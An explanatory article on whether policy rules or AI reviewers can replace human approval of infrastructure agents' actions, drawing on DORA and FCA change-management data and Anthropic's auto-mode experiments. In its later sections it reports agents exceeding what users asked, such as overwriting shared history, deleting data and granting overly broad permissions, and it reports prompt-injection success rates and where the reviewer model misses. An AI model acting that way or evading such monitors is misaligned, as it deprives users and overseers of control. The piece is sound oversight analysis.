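# Can policy-as-code replace human approval for AI agents that run infrastructure?

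## What an approval gate does and why agents strain it

An approval gate holds a change to a computer system, or a single action on it, until a named person approves it. Organisations put these gates in front of their infrastructure (the servers, networks, databases and access permissions their services run on) because one wrong command there can interrupt a service for everyone who uses it. The gate may be a weekly committee, a colleague who reads the proposal, or a dialog box with two buttons.

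AI agents have begun to do this work. An agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools, and an infrastructure agent has tools that read or change infrastructure. It can propose actions faster than anyone can read them. One answer is policy-as-code, in which people write the conditions for a safe change as rules in a formal language and keep those rules under version control. Software called a policy engine then evaluates the rules and allows or refuses each request. Whether this can replace a person's approval depends largely on what that approval achieved.

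### How a change reaches running systems

Much infrastructure is now managed as code. Engineers describe the servers and databases they want in configuration files, and a tool builds or alters the real ones to match. HashiCorp's *Core Terraform Workflow Overview* divides work with one such tool, Terraform, into writing, planning and applying. HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan* explains that Terraform makes the plan by comparing the files with the current state of the infrastructure and listing what it would create, update or destroy. An engineer working alone reads the list and types "yes", the only word Terraform accepts as approval.

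On a team, a colleague reviews the plan alongside the edited files before the edit is merged into the shared version. HashiCorp advises reviewing the plan again after the merge, because it can differ from the one the colleague approved if someone else's edit was merged first or somebody changed a server by hand. Many organisations run these steps in a deployment pipeline, an automated sequence that tests a change, applies it to live systems and stops if a step fails.

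Direct calls skip all of this. Cloud providers offer their operations through an application programming interface (API), so one command can restart a server without a file, a plan or a colleague's involvement. In May, Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2026), released a managed server that lets agents call any AWS API with a single tool, within the permissions their credentials grant. AWS says this covers more than 15,000 operations. It also observes that agents asked to build infrastructure tend to use the command line instead of its infrastructure-as-code tools, and that they write access permissions far broader than the job needs. So the plan that human reviewers have learned to read may not exist when an agent does the work.

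Suppose that a company's billing-report service starts failing and an engineer tells an agent to repair it. The agent could propose any of these:

- (a) restart the service;
- (b) move it to larger servers;
- (c) delete its whole environment, database included, and build it again.

Each action might stop the error messages. The restart interrupts service for perhaps a minute. Larger servers cost money every month until somebody notices and shrinks them. The rebuild permanently erases the database's contents unless a usable copy exists elsewhere. Engineers use the term "blast radius" for how much of a system, and how many of its users, one wrong action can harm. The blast radius of (c) includes everyone who needs a past bill.

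### Approving a change and approving an action

"Human approval" can mean a decision on a whole change, including its purpose, contents and timing, or a decision on one command that an agent is about to run. People who argue about replacing it often switch between these meanings.

Traditionally, a change advisory board (CAB) from outside the delivery team reviews and approves changes to production, the live systems that customers use. Peer review is a lighter alternative, in which a colleague of the author approves the change, usually in the code repository. Google Cloud's DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA) programme recommends peer review backed by automated tests, and reports finding no evidence that more formal external review is associated with fewer failed changes.

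A permission prompt lets the agent's user approve or deny a single action before it runs. Microsoft documents a typical one for Azure SRE Agent, its agent for keeping cloud services running. In the sample message, the agent reports that a service is slow because memory is nearly full, proposes a restart, warns of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime and offers two buttons, Approve and Deny. Commands that only read information run without approval, as do some actions that are not infrastructure operations, such as sending an email.

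Someone approving a prompt sees less than someone reviewing a change. In a prompt, a deletion that makes sense as the fourth step of an agreed migration looks the same as one that makes no sense. The prompt also usually goes to the person who asked for the work, so nobody else checks it unless the organisation restricts who may answer, as Microsoft does by limiting approval to the agent's administrators. Prompts are also far more frequent than change reviews. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that developers using the company's coding agent face "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions a day. Users rejected 3% of these individual requests but 39% of the agent's plans, which describe intended work rather than listing computed changes as Terraform's plans do. A plan for a day's work contains more to disagree with than a command to list some files, so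 the gap doesn't show that people read plans more carefully. But it does suggest that a figure for one gate is a poor guide to the other.

Anthropic's replacement for the prompts is model-based review, in which a second AI model judges each proposed action. Unlike a policy-as-code engine, which always gives the same answer when the request, rules and data are the same, a model can give different answers to the same request. Anthropic still recommends that users themselves review an agent's high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

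### Changes that nobody approves one by one

ITIL, a widely used framework for running IT services, defines a change as adding, modifying or removing anything that could affect a service, even indirectly (quoted in AWS's *Change Enablement in the Cloud*, 2024). It sorts changes into three classes.

A standard change is low-risk, common, and documented step by step. Because someone approved the procedure in advance, teams can follow it without peer or change advisory board approval each time, according to *Change types*, ServiceNow's documentation for its widely used change-tracking product. A normal change needs its own assessment and authorisation. *Change Enablement*, Metro State University's version of the scheme, scales the assessment to the risk. An emergency change has to go in as soon as possible, typically to end a major incident. ITSM.tools' *Change Enablement in ITIL 4* describes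 a shortened approval before the change and a review after it. The same guide notes that the "change authority", whoever or whatever authorises a given type of change, may be an automated process in a pipeline. ITSM.tools' *ITIL (Version 5) Explained* reported that the newer edition of the framework left the practice guides unchanged, with updates planned for the second half of 2026.

Releasing changes automatically, without asking anyone, is already accepted practice within limits, and AWS wants to widen those limits. In its scheme, an organisation certifies a whole pipeline for a type of change, and the pipeline may then deploy changes of that type on demand. People still approve the procedure, but not each use of it. For example, servers that an automatic scaling rule adds under heavy load need no change ticket, while the rule itself and the template for the servers stay under change control.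 AWS sells the tools for doing this, and it concedes that certifying a pipeline doesn't guarantee that a change will do no harm.

Agents fit this class awkwardly. Restarting a service is a typical standard change, but ServiceNow's definition also requires repeatable steps and a proven history of success, and Microsoft advertises its agent as different from a script. The agent may respond to the same symptom by restarting a service on one occasion and adding capacity on another, depending on what it finds. Even if each action has an excellent record, the agent's way of choosing between them may have none. Microsoft advises customers to build that record by watching the agent's recommendations for two to four weeks, then letting it act alone on the patterns they consistently approve.

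### What the approver is there to do

*Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues in the Google engineers' book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), lists what an organisation gains by requiring a second person's consent. This requirement prevents mistakes, discourages malicious insiders, forces an outside attacker to compromise one more person, leaves a record for later investigation, and reassures customers. If we include what DORA and HashiCorp expect of reviewers, an approval can do up to five separate jobs.

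It catches errors. The agent may have the right idea and the wrong server, or may take the production database for a test copy.

An approval gate confirms that somebody wants the action. Even if proposal (b) is technically faultless, the finance department might prefer slow reports to a bigger bill. HashiCorp asks reviewers to check whether the plan does what its author intended and, separately, whether the team wants the change now.

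An approval gate helps teams coordinate changes. Another team may be halfway through moving the same database, or the end of the month may be a bad time to interrupt billing. A reviewer who knows this can delay the change or warn the people it affects. DORA recommends taking detailed code review away from change advisory boards but leaving them this coordination role, which it calls vital.

An approval gate stops one person acting alone. Auditors call this segregation of duties, the requirement that nobody can both make and approve the same change. It protects against a dishonest employee and an outsider who has stolen one employee's password. The protection depends on how free the second person is to refuse, and Barrett and colleagues point out that an engineer may not feel able to turn down a manager or someone standing over their desk.

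An approval gate also records who is responsible. A log can do part of this. Microsoft, for example, stores the agent's identity, the exact operation, the time, the condition that triggered it and the result. An approval adds the name of a person who accepted the change before it happened, which some regulators and auditors ask for.

A replacement could do the first of these jobs better than people do and still not do the third, so it needs to be judged on each job separately.

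### When there are not enough hours

The practical complaint against approval gates is that agents can propose actions faster than people can review them. If a fleet of agents proposes 1,000 actions a day, and a reviewer needs two minutes to read each one, look up what it affects and decide, the reviews take about 33 hours a day. That would fill four eight-hour shifts and part of a fifth. If the actions arrive evenly around the clock, about 42 come in every hour, and one reviewer can clear 30. After eight hours, about 93 actions are waiting, and the newest will wait about three hours for a decision. A single reviewer who had to get through all 1,000 in one shift would have 29 seconds for each.

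These figures are illustrative, and changing them could change the conclusion. An agent investigating a fault mostly reads, so a gate that lets reads through may face only a tenth of the traffic. Reviewing a hundred actions at two minutes each takes three hours and twenty minutes, which is unpleasant but possible. Two minutes is also more than a restart needs and much too short for a plan that touches forty resources. DORA lists treating all changes equally as a common mistake in change approval, because reviewers then have no attention left for the changes that need it. The load on reviewers depends mainly on how many actions reach them, and the organisation sets that number when it decides what to gate.

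An approval gate delays urgent fixes even when the queue is empty. Microsoft gives the example of an alert at 3:47 in the morning. Memory on a production service has climbed for two hours to 94%, nobody has deployed anything recently, and a restart fixed the same problem before. From this, the agent proposes a restart, but in review mode the proposal waits in a chat thread until someone presses Approve. After the restart, memory falls to 42%. If the engineer on call needs twenty minutes to wake up, log in and read the thread, the service keeps failing for those twenty minutes, although the restart would interrupt it for only one.

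It helps to write the trade-off down. Let *p* be the chance that the proposed action is a mistake, *c* the chance that the approver would catch it, *H* the harm the mistake would do, *t* the waiting time and *w* the cost of each minute of waiting. Looking only at the catching of errors, the gate is worth its delay when

*c* × *p* × *H* > *t* × *w*.

If harm is measured in minutes of outage, *w* is 1 while the service is down. For the restart, *H* is about one minute and *t* is twenty, so even an approver who caught every mistake would not justify the wait. For the rebuild, if losing the database does as much harm as a week of outage, roughly 10,000 minutes, the gate is worthwhile when there is more than one chance in 500 that the agent is wrong and the approver notices. For a billing report that nobody will open before nine o'clock, *w* is close to zero at night, so almost any chance of catching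 a mistake justifies waiting until morning. Microsoft recommends review mode for production incidents, although its incident response plans default to autonomous mode.

### The case for replacement

The argument for removing the human gate depends on more than the gate being slow. It has four premises, and all of them must be true for rules to take over every job the approver did.

1. Human approval, as organisations actually practise it, catches little. CABs do not lower the change failure rate (the share of production changes that cause an incident, a rollback or an urgent fix), and people who face a stream of permission prompts click through them. Removing the gate would then give up little protection.

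2. Rules can express the checks that a competent approver would make. HashiCorp's *Policy as code, explained* gives a small specimen, a policy that admits only three sizes of server and requires each server to carry a name. The check runs between plan and apply. That position makes it an enforcement point, a place where a request stops until the policy engine has answered. Proposal (b) would fail there if it asked for a fourth size.

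3. Staged release contains what the rules miss. In a staged rollout, a change goes to a small share of systems or users first and spreads only while measurements stay healthy. If they worsen, automation performs a rollback, returning the system to its state before the change. On this premise a mistake that gets past the rules harms a few users for a few minutes.

4. Accountability survives. Named people write the rules, other named people approve them, and the log ties every action to the rule that allowed it. An auditor or a court that wants to know who answers for a deleted database would still find somebody, even though nobody approved the deletion itself.

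## What studies of change advisory boards found

The first premise, that human approval catches little, rests largely on research into change advisory boards. Most of this research comes from yearly surveys of software teams by the group now called DORA. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has also examined records of changes at financial firms it regulates. Both found little sign that boards prevent failures, but the researchers who ran the surveys still recommended that changes be approved through peer review.

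### The surveys behind the case against boards

Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report* analysed more than 9,200 survey responses about DevOps, a way of working in which developers and operations staff cooperate closely and automate much of the work of getting code into use. It scored each organisation's IT performance on how often it released software, how long a finished change took to reach users, and how quickly it recovered from a failure. Scores were lower where releases required outside approval and higher where teams relied on peer review. The researchers were surprised to find that outside approval made no difference to recovery times and had "only a negligible effect on reducing failed changes".

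That last finding calls for caution, because respondents to the same survey probably knew their change failure rate only roughly. The researchers had tried to include the rate in their measure of IT performance, but dropped it because it did not vary with the other measures. They then found that it did not correlate strongly with any specific practice, including automated testing and version control. Most engineers would still expect testing to reduce failures, and if the survey missed that benefit, it could have missed a real benefit from boards too. Peer review's good score covered only speed and recovery, so the 2014 survey gave no evidence that it prevents failed changes.

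Three of those researchers, Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, went further in *Accelerate* (2018), a book that draws on the surveys from 2014 to 2017. They found that external approval correlated with longer lead times, less frequent releases and slower recovery, but not with the change failure rate. They concluded that it was "worse than having no change approval process at all". Johnston (2021), who writes for a company that sells automated change control, quotes this passage in *What the FCA found when analyzing 1 million production changes* and calls boards "risk theatre".

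That sentence from *Accelerate* seems to strongly support removing human approval, because it implies that some teams with no approval process did better than teams with a board. But much of their advantage was speed, and a team that can do without approval may be running a system that few people would miss if it went down for an hour.

### What the 2019 survey found, and how

DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019) examined the question more directly, through a survey of almost 1,000 people. DORA had no list of everyone who works in the field, so it advertised the survey through mailing lists and social media and asked people to pass it on. It acknowledges that the sample is probably limited to organisations that already know about DevOps.

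Respondents rated their agreement with statements about two kinds of approval process. A formal process required an outside board or a senior manager to approve significant changes. A process was clear if team members knew each step from "submitted" to "accepted" and were confident of getting through it in good time. A process could in principle be both. DORA then sorted respondents into four groups by their answers about speed and stability.

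| Group | Share of respondents | How often they release | Change failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite | 20% | several times a day | 0–15% |
| High | 23% | daily to weekly | 0–15% |
| Medium | 44% | weekly to monthly | 0–15% |
| Low | 12% | monthly to twice a year | 46–60% |

Respondents with a formal process were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers, while those with a clear process were 1.8 times more likely to be elite performers. DORA also fitted a structural equation model, which estimates how strongly groups of answers are related. The link between change approval and delivery performance was statistically significant at the usual threshold (*p* < 0.05), while most links in the model met a much stricter one (*p* < 0.001).

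Even with the figure of 2.6, most organisations with a formal process are not low performers, because low performers are a small group. If half of the respondents had a formal process, for example, about 17% of them would be low performers, against 7% of the rest. Two of the four measures that define the groups are also release frequency and the time from finished code to live service. A weekly board meeting worsens both because changes have to wait for it, so an organisation can fall into a lower group without having more outages.

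DORA found no sign that formal approval reduces failed changes, but it measured failures on a six-step scale whose best step covers everything from 0% to 15%. A board that cut failures from 6% of changes to 2% would prevent two thirds of them, yet both rates fall within that step. The result is good evidence against a large benefit, but the study could have missed a modest one.

DORA's wording sometimes goes further than its data. In its summary of findings, DORA writes that boards harm both "speed and stability". Elsewhere it says the 2014 survey found a negative correlation between heavyweight approval and change failure rates, which, taken literally, would mean that heavyweight approval went with lower failure rates. The 2014 researchers reported only a negligible effect.

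### How a safety check could make releases riskier

DORA attributes the harm to delay. Teams that have to wait for approval batch their changes into large releases, which are more likely to fail and have a bigger effect when they do. DORA tested this hypothesis on its survey data and found support for it.

Some of the effect is plain arithmetic. Suppose that a team finishes one edit each working day and that each edit has a 1% chance of breaking something. If the team releases daily, 1% of its releases fail. If a board meets once a month, each release contains about 20 edits, and the chance that at least one of them is faulty is

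1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%.

A quarterly release of 60 edits would fail about 45% of the time, even though the team makes one mistake per hundred edits in all three cases. Part of the gap between DORA's low performers and everyone else could therefore come from counting failures per release when releases differ so much in size.

Large releases are also harder to debug and roll back. When a release of 20 edits fails, the cause could be any one of them, or any of 190 pairs of edits that might be harmless separately but harmful together, whereas a release of one edit leaves only that edit to check. If one of the 20 edits is faulty, a rollback also removes the 19 that worked. DORA describes a vicious cycle in which managers respond to failures by adding approvals, which lengthen the wait and make the next release larger.

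If this is right, *Accelerate* could have found no correlation because boards catch some faults while the waiting creates others, and the two effects cancel out. A check that took seconds, whether by a policy engine or an attentive colleague, could then catch faults without the delay that creates new ones. Both effects could also be small, and the survey data fit either explanation.

### A million changes at British financial firms

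The FCA's review, published in February 2021, covered production changes that a sample of financial firms made in 2019. Its advantage over the surveys is that it used counts of changes and incidents instead of people's estimates. The law firm HSF Kramer (2021) reports that 1.6% of changes resulted in an incident, for a total of 13,767 incidents, 14% of which affected customers. Pinsent Masons' *New FCA report highlights technology change risk to consumers* adds that major changes caused incidents 3.8% of the time, about 2,600 in all, and emergency changes 1.5% of the time.

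These numbers don't quite fit the "over one million" changes that both firms mention. At a rate of 1.6%, 13,767 incidents would come from about 860,000 changes. Pinsent Masons gives around 80 customer-facing incidents per firm, which implies about 24 firms, and FinTech Futures' *More than 90% of UK's financial firms still rely on legacy tech* gives an average of about 35,000 changes per firm, which makes a similar total of 840,000. So the 1.6% rate looks right, and the FCA may have calculated it from somewhat fewer changes than it collected. FinTech Futures also gives 1.6% in one place as the rate for smaller changes alone, but this appears to be a mistake, because excluding major changes leaves a rate of about 1.4%.

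Emergency changes failed slightly less often than average, even though firms rush them through with less scrutiny than usual. One possible explanation is that the usual scrutiny achieves nothing. Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (2021) reports two others from the FCA, that people are more alert to risk in an emergency and that an incident may already be open when the change is made. In the second case, staff might log a failed repair under the existing incident instead of counting it as a new one.

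Boards approved 93% of the major changes they reviewed, according to FinTech Futures, and in some firms the board rejected no changes all year. The FCA wrote that this "raises questions over the effectiveness of CABs as an assurance mechanism". It also linked heavy reliance on manual review to failed changes. Consistent with DORA's account of batch size, it linked smaller, more frequent releases to successful changes. However, firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year had proportionally fewer incidents from change.

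### What a 93% approval rate can mean

A board can approve 93% of major changes without rubber-stamping them, because most changes are harmless. If 4% of them would cause an incident, a board that never made a mistake would approve the other 96%.

The number of incidents that the boards prevented depends on which changes they rejected, so it can't be worked out from their 93% approval rate alone. The FCA's figures imply that about 68,000 major changes went live. If boards reviewed all of these and their rejections were final, they turned down about 5,000 others. If each of those 5,000 would have caused an incident, the boards prevented two thirds of the incidents that major changes would otherwise have caused. If the rejected changes were only as risky as the approved ones, the boards prevented about 200 incidents, or 7%, and 2,600 still happened.

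Boards that rejected nothing are harder to defend. An average firm in the sample would have made about 2,850 major changes in the year and had 108 incidents from them, and a board that approved every change would have approved the ones that caused those incidents. Such a board might still have helped without rejecting anything, because engineers may test a change more carefully if they must explain it to a committee, and may never submit a reckless one. Simmons & Simmons also reports the FCA's suggestion that boards work more as "flight control" than as assurance. In that role, a board could usefully schedule two database migrations at different times without refusing either.

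### Whether boards cause the trouble

Poor release performance may lead organisations to set up change advisory boards, rather than the other way round. DORA itself warns that organisations often respond to release problems with heavier approval. It means this as advice against boards, but the same pattern could explain why organisations with boards perform worse, and a survey taken at a single point in time can't show which came first. DORA's model takes the direction of each link from theory and uses the data only to estimate its strength.

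Company size could produce the same pattern. DORA found that organisations with more than 5,000 employees perform worse, and suggests this is likely due to heavyweight processes and tightly coupled systems, in which a change to one part easily breaks another. If large companies tend to have both, their software may cause some of the poor performance attributed to their boards.

A company could distinguish between these explanations by randomly assigning changes to review by a board or by a colleague, then comparing incidents. But DORA points out that companies won't sacrifice profits to fit into researchers' control groups. The experiment would also take a long time. If a board reduced incidents from major changes by a third, from 3.8% to about 2.5%, a company would need nearly 3,000 major changes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The average firm in the FCA's sample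 would take about two years to make that many. A single firm therefore can't easily tell from its own records whether its board works, which may help explain why boards survive without evidence either way. Agents that made 1,000 comparable changes a day would reach the required number in six days.

### A colleague instead of a committee

Surveys by Puppet, which sells infrastructure automation, produced results broadly consistent with DORA's. Puppet's *2017 State of DevOps Report* found that high performers automate more of their change approval than other teams do. In its *2020 State of DevOps Report*, firms with advanced DevOps practices were nearly three times as likely as beginners to have highly effective change management. The most effective firms relied on automated testing, deployment and risk reduction. Their approval processes were less rigid and "much less manual", which does not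 rule out some manual approval.

DORA more explicitly calls for both peer review of every change and automated limits, either of which can stop a change. The review can happen while two colleagues write the change together. DORA's example of a limit is a check that blocks any change that would raise computing or storage costs above a threshold, even if a colleague has approved it. Such a check would stop proposal (b), the move to larger servers for the billing reports, if the servers were expensive enough.

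DORA's work is weak support for removing people from approval, because it favors moving the human check from a distant committee to someone who knows the code, and doing it earlier. DORA objects to who does the approving, arguing that people so far from a change may not understand its implications. The 2019 results don't show whether a team could also drop the colleague's review and keep only the automated checks.

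### What happens when AI writes the changes

DORA's more recent surveys cover AI directly. DeBellis, Storer and colleagues (2025), in *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report*, drew on nearly 5,000 survey responses and more than 100 hours of qualitative data. They describe AI as an amplifier that magnifies the strengths of good organisations and the dysfunctions of struggling ones. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, summarises the main result as AI improving throughput, but often reducing stability.

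The analyst firm RedMonk (2025) quotes DORA's explanation of its estimates, which compare two people with the same traits, environment and processes, one of whom uses AI more. The heavier user will report being more effective and will also report more instability in software delivery. The estimates are still correlations between questionnaire answers, although they account for more differences between respondents than a raw comparison would.

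Only the throughput result is new. In DORA's 2024 survey, a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% lower throughput and 7.2% lower stability, according to *AI Impact Brief*, a marketing page. The page also quotes Laura Tacho, who attributes the risk to larger batches rather than "garbage code". If she is right, the large batches that DORA blamed on slow boards have come back without the boards, because a developer with an AI assistant can produce a very large edit in an afternoon. Google Cloud (2025) attributes the instability to a rising volume of changes in organisations that lack strong automated testing, mature version control and fast feedback. DORA's lead, Nathen Harvey, told TechTarget that he was not surprised to see throughput improve first, because the pressure is always to move faster.

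DORA published a further report in May 2026, on the financial return from AI. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), a blog post about it, gives three figures for stability after AI adoption. Monthly incidents rise by nearly 60%, incidents per pull request (a set of edits that someone submits for review) rise by 242%, and the change failure rate in DORA's model rises from 5% to 6%. The first two are hard to reconcile, because together they imply that the number of pull requests fell by about half, yet teams that adopt AI complete more work. They probably come from different samples. The first and third are compatible. If incidents rise by 60% and the failure rate by a fifth, the number of changes must rise by about a third. On those figures, the extra changes add more incidents than the higher failure rate does, but the 5% and 6% come from a model and may not describe any actual team.

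Instability may be temporary. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) reports on more than 22 million automated build-and-test runs from August 2026. Success rates on the main branch, the shared version of the code, had recovered from a five-year low, and developers were repairing failures sooner. A successful run shows only that the code passed its tests, so these rates are weak evidence about outages. But they come from logs rather than opinions, and they suggest that automated checking has begun to catch up. Reviewing and integrating changes had not become nearly as easy.

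### Where agents differ from the people in the surveys

All of this concerns developers who use AI to write code. An agent that runs infrastructure differs from them in ways that matter for approval, most obviously in the volume of changes. The average firm in the FCA's sample made about 95 production changes a day, and a fleet of agents might propose ten times as many. Even with people in charge, Spotify's merged changes more than doubled as developers adopted AI, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026), and the company revised its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity. If the failure rate stays the same, doubling the number of changes also doubles the number of incidents.

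The case against boards therefore carries over easily, since a committee that tried to examine that many changes would cause the delay that DORA warns about. But volume also strains peer review. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery*, reports that teams feel pressure on their reviews and worry about reliability. In a conference talk, *AI is an Amplifier*, Harvey (2026) argued that engineering leaders must move beyond bottlenecks like code review, whereas DORA's 2019 advice treated code review as the quick alternative to boards.

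Agents can also repeat one error across many changes. In the DevOps Paradox podcast episode *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), Viktor Farcic explains that an agent reads how a team already does things and produces more of the same, so unreliable tests lead to more unreliable tests. With infrastructure, the equivalent might be an instruction that wrongly describes every database with "tmp" in its name as disposable. Twenty copies of an agent with that instruction could all make the same mistake on the same day, which twenty engineers would be unlikely to do.

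An average failure rate can hide this risk. Suppose agents make 1,000 changes a day and each has a 1% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, about ten changes fail each day, and the number is almost always between three and twenty. Suppose instead that all failures come from a shared bad instruction, which is present on one day in a hundred and ruins every change made that day. Then nothing fails on 99 days out of a hundred, and all 1,000 changes fail on the other. The long-run change failure rate, which researchers used to judge boards, is 1% in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. A colleague who reviews one change at a time might also miss the pattern. Somebody who watches all the changes together, as the FCA's flight controllers do, has a better chance of noticing it.

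An agent also bears no consequences. An engineer who breaks the billing database may spend the night restoring it and the next morning explaining what happened. Knowing this gives engineers a reason to check their own work. No survey of approval processes measures this incentive, because every team surveyed had it. The person who set the agent its task may still feel some of this pressure, but less if they never saw the command.

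Under DORA's preferred arrangement, at least two people, the author and a colleague, have thought about each change. If an agent writes the change, only the person approving it has thought about it, and if a policy engine replaces that person, possibly nobody has. Even on the teams in *Accelerate* that had no approval process, someone had written each change and could explain why it was there, because those teams worked before agents wrote production changes.

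## How well people catch dangerous agent actions

An approval gate should guarantee that at least one person has thought about an agent's action before it happens. In 2026, several groups of researchers tested this by mixing harmful actions with harmless ones and counting how many the approvers refused. People approved many of the harmful actions, and in the largest experiment they approved most of them. This supports the first premise of the case for replacing human approval, which is that people often miss dangerous actions. It is weaker support for replacing them with written rules, because the best reviewer in the largest experiment was a second AI model.

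### One dangerous command in a long session

Anthropic published the largest experiment in August 2026, when it announced that model-based review would replace permission prompts as the default in its coding agent. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to use the agent in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

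The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), and Anthropic's model-based reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic reports that the model alone caught 800 and the testers alone caught 6. The other figures in this table come from subtraction.

| | Model blocked it | Model allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Adding a person as a second check behind the model would have helped little. Testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the model allowed (right-hand column), so using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

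Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the model's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention after many similar requests. Part of the drop may have another cause. Testers who approve without reading get through more prompts, so they may make up more of the group late in a session, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random. Fatigue also can't explain much of why about five in six testers approved the command early on.

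Because approvers catch so few mistakes, an agent must be wrong more often for an approval gate to be worth its delay. In the proposal to rebuild the billing environment, a mistake does as much harm as 10,000 minutes of outage, and the approver takes 20 minutes to respond. If the approver caught every mistake, the wait would be worthwhile if the agent were wrong at least once in 500 attempts. With a 13.6% catch rate, the agent would have to be wrong about once in 70 attempts, and with a 5% catch rate, once in 25.

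Engineers would probably do better on their own systems. The testers had no database to lose, and some may have reasoned that nothing in a test environment was worth protecting. In a survey of software practitioners reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 82% of the 107 who answered questions about permissions also said they were more likely to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment. Anthropic also sells the model that outperformed the testers, and the model may be better at catching clearly dangerous commands than ambiguous ones. Still, engineers would have to catch more than six times as many commands as the testers did to match the model's 89%.

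### What developers do with prompts at work

Users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's usage data. As with the approval rates of change advisory boards, this figure alone doesn't prove that nobody reads the requests.

The settings users choose are better evidence. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the agent's command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run some shell commands without asking. For 5% of users the rule covered every command, and for another 43% it covered programs such as Python, which can do almost anything a shell command can. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all prompts switched off. Without automated review, these users' agents would often run commands with no review at all.

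Salerno and colleagues asked practitioners how they handle the prompts they do see. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that prompts defeat the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another said they had three hours to deliver a piece of work and read none of it.

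More than three quarters of practitioners also said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. If they do, a user could approve 97% of prompts and still catch the few dangerous ones. Anthropic's experiment is evidence against this, because most testers approved clearly dangerous commands. The two studies covered different people, and the survey relied on practitioners' descriptions of their own behavior.

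In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, including confirmed losses, demonstrated attacks and weaknesses that had not yet caused harm. Human review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt gave too little information to judge, with some reports in both groups. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the prompt doesn't show what the script contains. Public reports don't measure how often approval prevents harm, because few people report an accident they stopped.

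Anthropic tried to compare actual harm under manual approval and model-based review. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session for how much harm the agent did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. An unrequested action at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the sessions under model-based review.

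These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't give the rate of harm across all sessions. If the safety systems flagged 10 of every 1,000 manually approved sessions but 30 of every 1,000 under model-based review, serious unrequested harm would occur in 0.63 and 0.72 sessions per 1,000, respectively. Manual approval would then be slightly safer. Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The comparison agrees with the experiment but is too weak to resolve doubts about it.

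### How the model-based reviewer decides, and what it misses

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read files and edit those inside its project without review, partly because version control lets people inspect the edits later. Other actions, including most shell commands, go to the reviewer, which sees the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and the output of its tools because attackers can hide instructions there.

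The first of the review's two stages gives a fast yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it blocks an action, the second stage reasons about the action at more length and can reverse the block. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5%, and the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%. For a fleet that proposes 1,000 harmless actions a day, those rates would mean 85 needless interruptions with the first stage alone and 4 with both.

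The second stage also allows some actions that the first stage correctly flagged. Anthropic tested the reviewer on 52 real actions in which its agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The first stage missed 6.6% of these, and the full process missed 17%. With so few cases, the full process's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, the miss rate rose from 1.8% for the first stage to 5.7% for the full process.

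In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a pull request has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. The reviewer was better at recognising dangerous actions than at confirming that the user wanted them, and an approval gate has to do both.

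Miss rates were lower in later tests with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of these attacks to strengthen the reviewer, and the reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Among attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the strengthened reviewer caught about half of those the earlier version had missed. Anthropic cautions that 7% is not an estimate for ordinary use, because the attacks were designed to find the reviewer's weak points. An independent stress test by Ji and colleagues, which used deliberately ambiguous operations tasks, found far more misses than Anthropic had reported.

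Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three of Anthropic's models under model-based review. But even without a reviewer, the success rate against its latest models averaged only 0.09%. The effect of a reviewer is easier to see with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks succeeded 19% of the time when the model had full access and 5.8% of the time under OpenAI's own automatic review, a reduction of about 70%.

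Anthropic describes its reviewer as a substantial improvement for people who have switched prompts off, but arguably worse for anyone who approves each action carefully. It calls the reviewer "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". It advises users to review high-stakes production changes themselves, but this depends on their being careful. The August experiment measured typical approvers, so it can't show how much better a careful one would do.

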